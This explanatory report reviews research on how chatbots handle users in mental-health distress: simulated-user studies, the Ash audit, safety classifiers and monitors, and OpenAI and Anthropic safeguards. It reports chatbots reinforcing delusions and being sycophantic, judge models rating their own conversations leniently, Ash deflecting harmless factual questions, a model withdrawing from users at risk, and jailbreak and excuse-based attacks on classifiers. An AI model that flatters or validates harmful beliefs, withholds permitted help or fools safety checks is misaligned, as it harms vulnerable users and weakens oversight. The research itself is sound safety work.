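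Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, applied the least pressure. They wrote the users' messages in advance, so the users could not adapt to a refusal or follow up on a weak answer. Even so, an AI judge rated 37% of replies as making further harm more likely.

A chatbot can apparently reinforce a harmful belief without a jailbreak, at least in simulation. SIM-VAIL cannot show how often chatbots give out dangerous information without a jailbreak, because its simulated users could not ask for methods. Even if safeguards against dangerous information work well, they may do nothing to protect someone like Marek.

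### Eighteen reported cases and the stages of a crisis

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues started from 18 reported cases, three each involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. One appears to be Adam Raine's. They say AI demonstrably contributed to harm in all 18. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows for cases that a court has yet to decide.

GPT-5 varied the user's age, gender, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the users' messages, which followed clinical descriptions of how each condition gets worse. In one scenario, a young girl first tells the chatbot about her puppy. Later she calls the chatbot her secret best friend, hides it from her teacher and turns up late for ballet because she prefers its company. By the end she is frantic when it does not answer.

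The researchers sent these messages to four models. Three came from large companies, and the fourth, Euryale, is a community-made model popular for companionship and roleplay. GPT-5-mini rated whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither. The table shows the percentage of replies rated as making harm less likely. Stage 1 is early distress, and only the homicide scenarios have a fifth stage.

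| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 67.8 | 51.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.9 | 44.3 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 21.8 |
| Euryale | 26.0 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

The models handled early distress worse than the three later stages, except for Euryale, which did poorly at every stage. Even GPT-5 made things worse in 20.8% of its replies at stage 1, compared with 6.9% at stage 4. This is a problem for prevention, because a person is presumably easier to help before a crisis than during one.

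However, part of this early weakness may come from the judge's hindsight. The judge did not see the chatbot's earlier conversation with the user, but it received a description of each scenario that included the bad outcome. The chatbot did not have that information. A cheerful answer to a girl who says the chatbot is her best friend looks much worse to a reader who knows what happens to her.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also warn that three of the four models deteriorated severely at stage 5. For two of them, the apparent decline probably comes from comparing different conditions. Homicide scenarios were among the hardest at every stage. Gemma's replies helped more often at stage 5 (51.1%) than across all the homicide stages (37.8%), and Llama's helped about as often (21.8% and 23.6%). Only Euryale clearly got worse, with harmful replies rising from 77.4% across the homicide scenarios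 to 86.5% at stage 5.

Psychosis was a weak point here, as in SIM-VAIL. Excluding neutral replies, the four models helped in about half of the psychosis turns, compared with 77% for depression. Older users had 23.5% lower odds of a helpful reply than other adults, although age, gender and income together explained little of the variation.

### Whether to trust simulated users and AI judges

The SIM-VAIL team recruited 27 doctors to check the simulated users and the AI judge. In the final count, the doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, without knowing which chatbot had replied or what score the judge had given. They rated the realism of the simulated users' messages at 4.14 out of 5 on average, and 80% of these ratings were 4 or 5.

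The doctors' ratings are good evidence that single messages sound human. But each doctor saw only one message and one reply at a time, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether a person would behave like this over ten turns. Real people change the subject, lose interest or accept a point. Some also exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, far more than SIM-VAIL covers. A model's simulation of a depressed user may also reflect the people who appear most often in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that their profiles do not capture differences in culture, education and age.

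Doctors' safety ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When two doctors rated the same exchange, their ratings correlated at only 0.41. The judge's ratings therefore matched a doctor's about as well as another doctor's did, which makes it reasonable to use the judge, although the doctors' agreement with each other is a low standard. At 0.49, the two sets of scores share about a quarter of their variation, so the University of Oxford's phrase "substantial agreement" seems generous.

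Most of the doctors did not disclose a specialty, and those who did were mainly general practitioners and other non-specialists. Veith Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist and the study's lead author, scored a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.73 on a related measure, but he had helped choose the scales.

The judge's scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.9, and rewording the judge's instructions made almost no difference. This consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

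Models also tend to judge their own conversations leniently. Four of the audited models scored theirs 0.9 points less concerning on average than the other three judges did, and Grok 4 scored its own 1.76 points less concerning. Opus, which scored the whole conversations, was not one of the nine chatbots, and the researchers found no general tendency for judges to favour models from their own developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual turns, including its own, but its bias of 0.21 points is far too small to explain its lead.

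The 18-case study is harder to trust on this point because GPT-5 performed best in scenarios it had written, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

Both research teams accessed the models through developer interfaces, without the memory and extra safeguards of the apps. Matthew Nour, senior author of both SIM-VAIL and the paper on the loop, works for Microsoft AI, which is a possible conflict of interest. None of the nine audited models was Microsoft's.

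The biggest limitation is that no patient took part, so a high score means only that an AI judge considered a reply risky, not that anyone became more paranoid, slept less or harmed themselves. Weilnhammer and colleagues list the effect on real users as an open question, and only evidence from real people, such as the conversations collected from Ash, can begin to answer it.

### Monitoring whole conversations

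Dohnány and colleagues argue that the filters on deployed chatbots are relatively insensitive to early warning signs in how a conversation develops. Weilnhammer and colleagues want safeguards to focus on the first point where a chatbot validates too much, reassures too soon or joins in a risky plan. The published version of SIM-VAIL recommends firm limits for acute danger and gentle correction when milder failures repeat.

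Suppose a filter blocks any reply that scores 7 or more for concern, and the replies to Marek score 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 (invented numbers). The filter would let them all through. A monitor that tracked the scores across the whole conversation could react to the rise at 4 or 5, perhaps by instructing the chatbot to offer a more ordinary explanation of the meeting.

One correction would probably do little, given how small the effect was in SIM-VAIL, so the monitor might have to intervene several times. It would also interrupt some conversations that would have recovered without help. None of these studies tested such a monitor on real users.

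How much a monitor intrudes on privacy depends on how far back its records go. If it assessed each of Marek's short evening chats separately, it would find thirty fairly harmless conversations. To detect how his suspicions developed over the month, it would have to keep a record of them. That would be close to a psychiatric record, although no clinician wrote it and Marek only wanted to complain about work.

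Employees could read such a record, hackers could steal it, and it could end up in court, as Adam Raine's transcripts did. Users would also have to know about the monitoring to consent to it, and some would then stop confiding.

Weilnhammer and colleagues propose a next project that would use several kinds of data to infer a user's mental state. Better inference might reduce false alarms by helping a chatbot tell an excited entrepreneur from someone in a manic episode. But it would also make the stored information more sensitive, and a wrong inference could carry over into a user's later conversations.

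A company could limit the damage by storing only a running score, deleting it after a few weeks and letting users see or erase it. But a reviewer could not tell from the score alone whether an alarm was false. Monitoring within a single conversation needs no lasting record and could help people who talk for hours at a time, but it would not help Marek.

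## Ash, a chatbot built for mental health

Some of the best evidence on how often chatbots fail real people, which tests with simulated users cannot measure, concerns Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Slingshot AI released it in July 2025 after 18 months of development with 50,000 test users. By then, investors had put $93 million into the company, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). Slingshot AI presents Ash as a wellbeing app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships, but people also tell it about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The company has audited how Ash responds to such messages.

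### Two layers of protection

The first layer is the model that writes Ash's replies. Slingshot trained it on anonymised psychotherapy data and then on examples annotated by experts. It should detect signs of suicide or self-harm by itself and give crisis resources, such as the 988 line.

The second layer is a safety classifier that reads the user's messages without access to the model's replies or internal workings. First, a fast program turns each message into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might indicate risk. Slingshot trained this program on real use of the app rather than invented examples, and tuned it to miss as little as possible, which produces false alarms. A slower language model then checks the flags and discards the mistaken ones. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person.

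Stamatis and colleagues, who carried out the audit, give the example of a user who referred to self-harm in a private code. This can look harmless to a classifier, but the conversational model recognised it and gave crisis resources. The classifier is more useful when the model has good reason not to switch to a crisis message, such as when someone talks about a suicide attempt from years ago. The model can then continue the conversation while the banner still appears.

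This separation should also help against jailbreaks, since a user who persuades the model to play a character has not changed how the classifier works. The protection is partial because the classifier's second step is also a language model, which a good enough excuse might mislead.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge, which the team had calibrated against psychologists' ratings, assessed each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two licensed clinical psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

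Insel reports that the judge flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already caught. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found real risk in 80. In 77 of these, the model had given crisis resources even though no banner appeared. In the other three, which involved self-harm but not suicide risk, the user received neither crisis resources nor a banner.

The three failures amount to 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged, and 3.75% of the 80 that the classifier missed. The first version of the paper emphasised the 0.38%, but at least 264 of those 800 conversations were false alarms, which makes the rate look lower than it should. A more useful figure would be the share of people at risk who got no crisis resources. That share is 3 out of 536, or about 0.6%, if all 456 conversations that the classifier caught were genuine, and about 1%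 if only half were. These rates are still low, at least among the conversations that the judge flagged.

Ash needs both layers. The classifier caught at most 456 of 536 risky conversations (85%), so if Ash had relied on the classifier alone, at least one in seven would have ended with no crisis resources. The audit is less informative about how often the classifier makes up for the model's mistakes, because clinicians reviewed only conversations the classifier had missed.

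### The random sample of 600

If the judge also missed a conversation, no clinician would see it. The researchers made such misses more likely in December by sending conversations for review only if the judge had flagged them in at least three of its four readings. In September one flag had been enough, but that produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle.

A revised version of the paper adds a check for missed cases. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations from the full 20,000 without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six true cases of risk and no case in which Ash had failed to give crisis resources.

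By the December standard, the judge flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, including all six true cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, was therefore 6/11, or 54.5%, even though it correctly cleared 589 of the 594 conversations without risk, or 99.2%. As with counts of ChatGPT users at risk, the value was low because true cases were rare, with 99 harmless conversations for every risky one. If a fifth of the conversations had been risky, about 97% of the same judge's flags would have been correct.

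The results are also uncertain because the events are rare. The judge caught all six cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 54% to 100%, and the interval for its positive predictive value runs from about 23% to 83%.

The researchers used the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible failure rate. When a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*. For 600 conversations, that is 0.5%, or one in 200. If Ash failed at that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 600 conversations would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%. At a higher failure rate, the chance would be even lower.

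The 0.5% bound covers all conversations, but only 1% of them contained any risk, so the bound alone would allow Ash to fail in half of the risky ones. Finding no failures in the six risky conversations is likewise compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39% in such conversations. Nothing suggests that Ash fails nearly that often, and the larger audit points to a much lower rate, but the random sample is too small to confirm it. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample could miss rare but serious failures.

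Insel calls the overall results reassuring, partly because human care also misses some people. He notes that about one in two people who die by suicide were receiving mental-health treatment at the time.

### What the audit did not count as risk

The judge's instructions, which the researchers published, describe false alarms as deeply harmful because they can distress users and make them feel misunderstood. The judge was not supposed to flag users for hopelessness or feeling like a burden unless something suggested that they saw death as the answer. It was also usually supposed to clear users who denied any intent and were seeking help, even if they had passing thoughts of death.

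These rules are sensible for deciding when to interrupt someone with a crisis message, but they make the audit a poor test of whether Ash reinforces harmful narratives. If a user felt like a burden, a standard example of such a narrative, Ash could agree every night and the audit might record no failure. The judge also had to base its decision on the current session, using earlier ones only as background, so it might miss drift across sessions.

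Stamatis and colleagues say that the audit covers only suicide and self-harm, and that delusions, mania and disordered eating would each need separate validation. People who agreed to share their conversations may also differ from other users, for example in how distressed they are or how much they trust the app.

### Who ran the study and what it compared

Slingshot employees led the study. The paper credits the formal analysis to Matteo Malgaroli of New York University, whose research Slingshot partly funds, and states that funders had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. That statement is hard to apply to Slingshot, which employs four of the six authors. Outsiders also cannot check the clinicians' decisions, because the transcripts are private. Slingshot has good reason not to publish them, but it could let an outside team repeat the audit under a confidentiality agreement.

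Another criticism is that the researchers tested general-purpose models through developer interfaces, without the apps' extra safeguards. They reply that they also tested Ash with no classifier, banner or extra monitoring, which makes it a fair comparison of models. Ash gave harmful replies to 6.2% of a set of risky requests, compared with 42.7% for GPT-5.2, though Ash's rate doubled when the user added an excuse. On substance use, DeepSeek V3 gave harmful replies less often than Ash, at 4.1% compared with 9.9%.

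However, these tests do not measure how Ash's two layers work together. The audit does, but it includes no other chatbot. There is therefore no direct evidence that Ash is safer than ChatGPT in actual use.

The first version of the paper also compared Ash's failure rates in tests with its much lower failure rate in real use. A large gap was almost inevitable because nearly all the test requests were risky, while very few real conversations were.

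### Silence on harmless questions

Part of Ash's safety may come from not answering questions directly. The researchers asked each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The questions came from an earlier study by McBain and colleagues, in which clinicians rated how risky each would be to answer. The table shows the percentage of replies that answered directly instead of, for example, asking why the user wanted to know.

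| Model | Very high risk | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 61.9 | 89.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.7 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 93.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 66.1 | 92.4 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 54.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 64.6 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 19.4 | 68.6 | 63.0 |
| Ash | 0.2 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 26.6 | 5.3 |

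Ash looks far more careful than OpenAI's models on high-risk questions, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi were about as careful as Ash. Ash differed mainly in how rarely it answered harmless questions. It gave the number of suicides in the United States each year only 7% of the time. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, while every other model did so at least 74% of the time.

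When a user reported having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more often than any other model. It also usually answered people who were worried about a friend. Ash seems to respond to people who need help and deflect requests for facts, more like a therapist than a reference book. Even so, it is hard to see why a therapist would withhold a list of resources.

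Stamatis and colleagues reply that directness alone does not measure safety. Ash's pattern could reflect good judgement, a cautious policy or indiscriminate avoidance, and they suggest that clinicians grade the replies to find out which. PsyPost reported that the original study's researchers thought a chatbot might refuse to answer because of particular keywords in a question, without understanding the context.

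Avoidance can also be harmful, as when OLMo-2-32b withdrew from users at risk. *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, from Sentio, an institute that trains therapists, argues that this kind of failure is much harder to see than dangerous advice. Ash readily advises people who disclose suicidal thoughts, which counts in its favour here.

### From a phone number to a person

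An audit can show that people received crisis resources, but not whether they used them or felt better. The researchers acknowledge this and call for studies of how safety messages affect help-seeking.

Insel wants chatbots to actively hand people over to human help. A chatbot could connect someone directly to a crisis service, pass them to a navigator who books an appointment, or alert a human when the danger is high. He thinks chatbots could serve as a front door to mental-health care, detecting distress early and guiding people to further help.

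There is little evidence on the effect of just giving people a hotline, but there is more than the one study of uptake that Insel mentions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts in 2017 suggested a crisis. All of them received a list of crisis services. The app also asked roughly half of them how likely they were to use it, and offered those who were reluctant short answers to common worries, such as a fear that calling would bring the police.

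Hours later, 48.9% of this group reported using a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If nobody who didn't answer used a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or about one extra person using a service for every 23 in the group. Nobody verified the answers, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch trial, measured behaviour instead. It recruited people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to contact a helpline. Of those who finished, 33.1% clicked through to the helpline after a message tailored to their worries and 35.7% after a general one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the tailored message led people to rate themselves as more likely to get in touch later. This is a good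 reason to be cautious about the self-reports in the Koko trial.

The two trials suggest that a plain referral reaches a meaningful minority. They also suggest why it fails to reach others. In the Koko trial, the most common reason for reluctance was that people just wanted to chat, followed by not wanting the police involved. A handoff to a human counsellor within the same chat might suit the first group. An automatic alert could frighten off the second. Reiley suspects that the prospect of hospital made Sophie Rottenberg afraid to confide in her therapist.

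A chatbot can also direct a person in crisis to a doctor, relative or friend instead of a hotline. MindSite News' *Are We Reaching People in Crisis* (2026) describes a 2025 American survey in which 8.9% of adults reported a mental-health crisis in the past year. Fewer than one in five of those who sought help called the 988 hotline, and most turned to doctors, family or friends. A chatbot that helped someone write to their sister might therefore do more good than one that repeated the hotline's number.

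People can also drop out after they reach a human. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 41.9% of callers followed through on a crisis line's referral to health care. The rate was 76.7% among people already in treatment but 26.1% among everyone else, for whom an entry point to care presumably matters most. Some losses are easier to prevent. *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, found that an updated phone system connected more callers to counsellors, and faster.

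No trial appears to have compared a chatbot that hands users to a person with one that only gives them a hotline number. The closest may be a French trial that compares outreach by professionals with a list of resources for young people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for that trial. Insel's proposal is plausible, but for now it rests more on the weakness of hotline messages than on evidence that handoffs work.

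### Independent monitors

Ash's classifier is independent of its conversational model, but Slingshot built both and decides what counts as a failure. Outside groups have begun developing tools that could check the work of companies like Slingshot.

One of these, ASTRA, comes from Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. It reads a whole conversation and looks for eight problems, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested it on 100 conversations written by clinicians, many with only subtle signs of risk. ASTRA identified every user who indicated thoughts of self-harm, without wrongly flagging any others for it. It was worse at judging the chatbot, missing about a quarter of the inadequate responses to self-harm. That is a serious weakness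 because an outside monitor's main purpose is to catch the mistakes of the company's own product.

ASTRA's perfect score on users' self-harm is also less reliable than it looks. About a fifth of the test conversations contained thoughts of self-harm, compared with 1% in Ash's random sample. Based on the confidence interval, ASTRA could wrongly flag up to 5% of harmless conversations. At the 1% rate in Ash's sample, that would mean about five false alarms for every real case. Szoke and colleagues say their results do not show ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

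Other tools test a chatbot instead of monitoring its users. In VERA-MH (Bentley, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), simulated users at different levels of suicide risk talk to the chatbot, and an AI judge scores its replies against criteria that clinicians developed. The test is cheap to repeat whenever a company changes its model, but it has the usual weaknesses of simulated users and AI judges. Most of the people behind it work at Spring Health, a mental-health company, so it is independent of the chatbots' makers but not of the mental-health industry. In Mpathic's mPACT, trained psychologists hold the conversations, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). This probably makes the users more realistic, but it costs more and limits how many conversations the company can test.

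Unlike an audit of one company's users, tests like these can compare chatbots before people use them. A monitor like ASTRA could find problems that no tester had thought of, but it would need access to private conversations, and staff would have to deal with its flags. Szoke and colleagues suggest that such a monitor should perhaps lean towards false alarms, as smoke detectors do, if the organisation running it can respond to them. Slingshot's clinicians could not keep up with the flags from 10,000 conversations, and a popular chatbot would produce far more.

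## Changes to general-purpose chatbots since August 2025

Slingshot designed Ash for people in distress, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to add protections to chatbots that people also use for homework and code. In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promised to strengthen them. It was also researching how to make them work across separate chats, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicidal intent in one chat and then started another.

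In the companies' own tests, changes since August 2025 have made chatbots considerably better at handling explicit danger. There is less evidence that these changes stop a harmful narrative from building up gradually.

### Why safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI did not explain the weakening, but it probably has several causes. A language model writes each reply by continuing all the text before it, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic points out that a model tends to stay consistent with those replies, which makes its direction hard to change. If a chatbot has agreed with Marek, the suspicious insurance clerk, for fifty messages, a sceptical reply would not fit the conversation.

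OpenAI says its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, which are more common. If safety training consists mostly of short examples, the model has had less training in responding safely after 200 messages. Emotional disclosures may make this worse, since Lu and colleagues found that they push models away from the default assistant role.

Long conversations would produce more unsafe replies even if the chatbot's safeguards did not weaken along the way. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before it. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in *n* replies is then 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 5% for ten replies and 63% for 200. A per-reply failure rate that is tolerable for a quick question may be far too high for someone who talks to the chatbot for hours.

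Anthropic tested whether its late-2025 models could recover a conversation that had already gone wrong. Users had shared real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles through a feedback button, and Anthropic had newer models continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of which were poor. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 73% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

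The models did much worse on a similar test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction, but it still concluded that all three had significant room for improvement. It may be easier for a model to recognise a suicidal crisis late in a conversation than to stop agreeing with someone, which would make Marek harder to protect than a user who talks openly about suicide.

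### Retraining with clinicians

OpenAI's most basic change was to train GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, with a method called safe completions. This method teaches the model to give a partial or general answer when the details could be unsafe. It should help against reframing, because the limit depends on what the reply contains, and a false purpose doesn't make the details any safer. The method would do little about Marek's short story, since a convincing plot about scheming colleagues contains no dangerous details.

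On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies, rated the replies of different models and advised on the approach. OpenAI published the results later that month.

| Area | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use |
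|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

OpenAI defined what counted as a good reply, and outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. Each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and OpenAI used language models to grade the replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately rated more than 1,800 replies.

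The automated scores probably make the improvement look larger than it was. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If it chose them because the August model had failed on them, that model was bound to score badly, and a new model that failed equally often, but on other conversations, would seem better. OpenAI also trained the October model towards the definitions that the tests used.

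On psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell by 89% in the automated test but by only 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, a different baseline from the automated test's, so the difference in graders may not explain the whole gap. A 39% fall still leaves about six in ten of the undesired replies, although these were unusually hard conversations.

OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations based on real situations and selected for their high risk of failure. Its chart of long conversations covers users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The chart is directly relevant to what Adam Raine's parents allege, but not to a user like Marek, whose chatbot gradually comes to treat his suspicions as fact.

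### Moving conversations to other models

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published in September, announced a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that the company was testing this. He said that the system chooses a model for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

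Routing could interrupt both drift and a persona by passing sensitive messages to a more careful model. But the new model presumably continues from the same conversation, including the persona's instructions and all the earlier agreement. The switch also happens only if the system recognises a message as sensitive, and a message from Marek about who sat with whom at lunch would probably stay with the default model.

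Replacing an older model altogether removes the need to detect sensitive conversations. OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. People could still use older models, but OpenAI rerouted their sensitive conversations to safer models.

A newer model is not always safer, though. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compared GPT generations and found that GPT-4o gave the safest advice. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were worse in some respects than their predecessors at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with this by changing the system instructions on its website. Users can therefore get worse replies after an upgrade they did not ask for.

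### Carrying warning signs into later chats

In 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which add a record of earlier signs of risk to the model's context. They seem to be the closest any company has come to the persistent safety state that Schoene and Canca proposed. They should help when someone discloses a wish to hurt themselves and later gives a harmless purpose for a related question, because the model can still take the disclosure into account. They also cover users whose drift is spread over many short chats.

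OpenAI reported that safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a summary can affect later, unrelated conversations. ChatGPT might treat a novelist as a patient because her character was suicidal. Summaries can also miss people like Marek, who has never threatened anyone or mentioned suicide. A summary of his month might reasonably record nothing. Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that even an accurate summary may achieve little unless the model also has a protocol to follow.

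ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions. Taking breaks might slow drift for someone who talks for hours, but not for Marek, whose chats last ten minutes.

### Age prediction, parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI's protections for teenagers depend first on identifying them. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a system it was building to predict which users are under 18 and automatically move them to a more protected version of ChatGPT. By September 2026, it was training its models to follow stricter rules with anyone known or predicted to be a minor. One rule bans romantic roleplay, so it directly addresses personas. A 16-year-old who writes like an adult or borrows a parent's account could still get the adult version.

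With parental controls, also introduced after the August post, parents can shape how their children use ChatGPT and can receive safety notifications. An alert could help whether the user jailbroke the chatbot or the chatbot reinforced a harmful narrative, because it does not rely on the model to resist. But alerts only work if the family has linked its accounts and the system recognises the risk, which it failed to do for the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers.

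Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. ChatGPT had no such feature when Sophie Rottenberg confided in Harry, its therapist persona.

It is hard to know whether Sophie would have used the feature. She hid her thoughts from her therapist and, for a time, from her family, and people who do this may be the least likely to nominate a contact. The feature may work best for people who sign up while they are well, just as some patients decide in advance how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis.

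Anthropic relies more on directing users to help. A classifier on Claude.ai scans active conversations and can trigger a banner that offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or local resources. ThroughLine, a crisis-support company, supplies services for more than 170 countries. Like Ash's banner, Claude.ai's can appear whatever the model writes, so giving the model a persona should not disable it. However, nobody else learns of the danger unless the user acts on the banner.

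### Test results for the 2026 models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a type of test that is much closer to real emotional conversations than a blunt question is. In these conversations, typically no single message reveals that the user may intend self-harm or violence, but the conversation as a whole can. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on these tests, which it also ran with safety context from other conversations.

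GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of under-18 tests, including self-harm and emotional reliance. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI designed these tests around some of its hardest cases from real use, and it warns against reading the results as failure rates in ordinary conversations.

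OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks, but this claim is only partly relevant to emotional conversations. One test uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity. AI models wrote the prompts, and half came from a model whose attacks OpenAI had not used in training. In another test, automated attackers adapt to GPT-6 Astra's answers over several turns, and it passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. That standard is suitably strict for long conversations, but the attackers seek dangerous assistance rather than the agreement that many people in distress want.

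Outside evidence supports some of OpenAI's progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate in Mock and colleagues' simulations of teenagers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives more detailed figures on suicide and self-harm. Fable is the version for the general public. When Anthropic tested the model without system instructions on single messages that posed a potential risk, 99.3% of its replies were harmless. Longer conversations were much harder. The table shows the percentage of these conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

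| Model | Without system instructions | With the Claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60 ± 14 | 94 ± 7 |
| Opus 5 | 69 ± 9 | 90 ± 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 63 ± 10 | 90 ± 6 |
| Fable 5 | 58 ± 14 | 100 |
| Mythos 5 | 54 ± 14 | not available |

Anthropic's policy experts described each simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. Claude Opus 4.6 then played the user, and Anthropic graded the conversations against its own criteria. The margins of error are too wide to rank these models reliably, but the effect of the instructions is clear. Apps that other companies build on Claude do not automatically get the Claude.ai instructions, and Anthropic encourages their developers to add similar safeguards.

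Anthropic routinely updates its tests, so Fable 5.1's 60% may not be comparable to the apparently better 86% that the company reported for Opus 4.5 in late 2025, also without system instructions.

Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that the new model was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and no longer promised that calls to crisis lines would always stay confidential. But the new model sometimes treated self-harm as an understandable way of coping, or strengthened a user's fears about seeking help. The same replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. Before launch, Anthropic added an instruction that it says partly fixed the problem.

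In conversations about eating disorders, the model was less likely to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant, which should reduce emotional reliance. Anthropic's experts assessed these longer conversations only by reading them, so there is no score to compare.

Anthropic's late-2025 figures on delusion and sycophancy come from simulated conversations. One Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges, another graded the transcript, and staff checked some of the results. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for encouraging delusions and for sycophancy. These scores are relative, so they do not show how often the models still encourage delusions. Anthropic has released the testing tool, so outsiders can run it on any company's models.

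Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and results for Fable 5.1 may not carry over to it.

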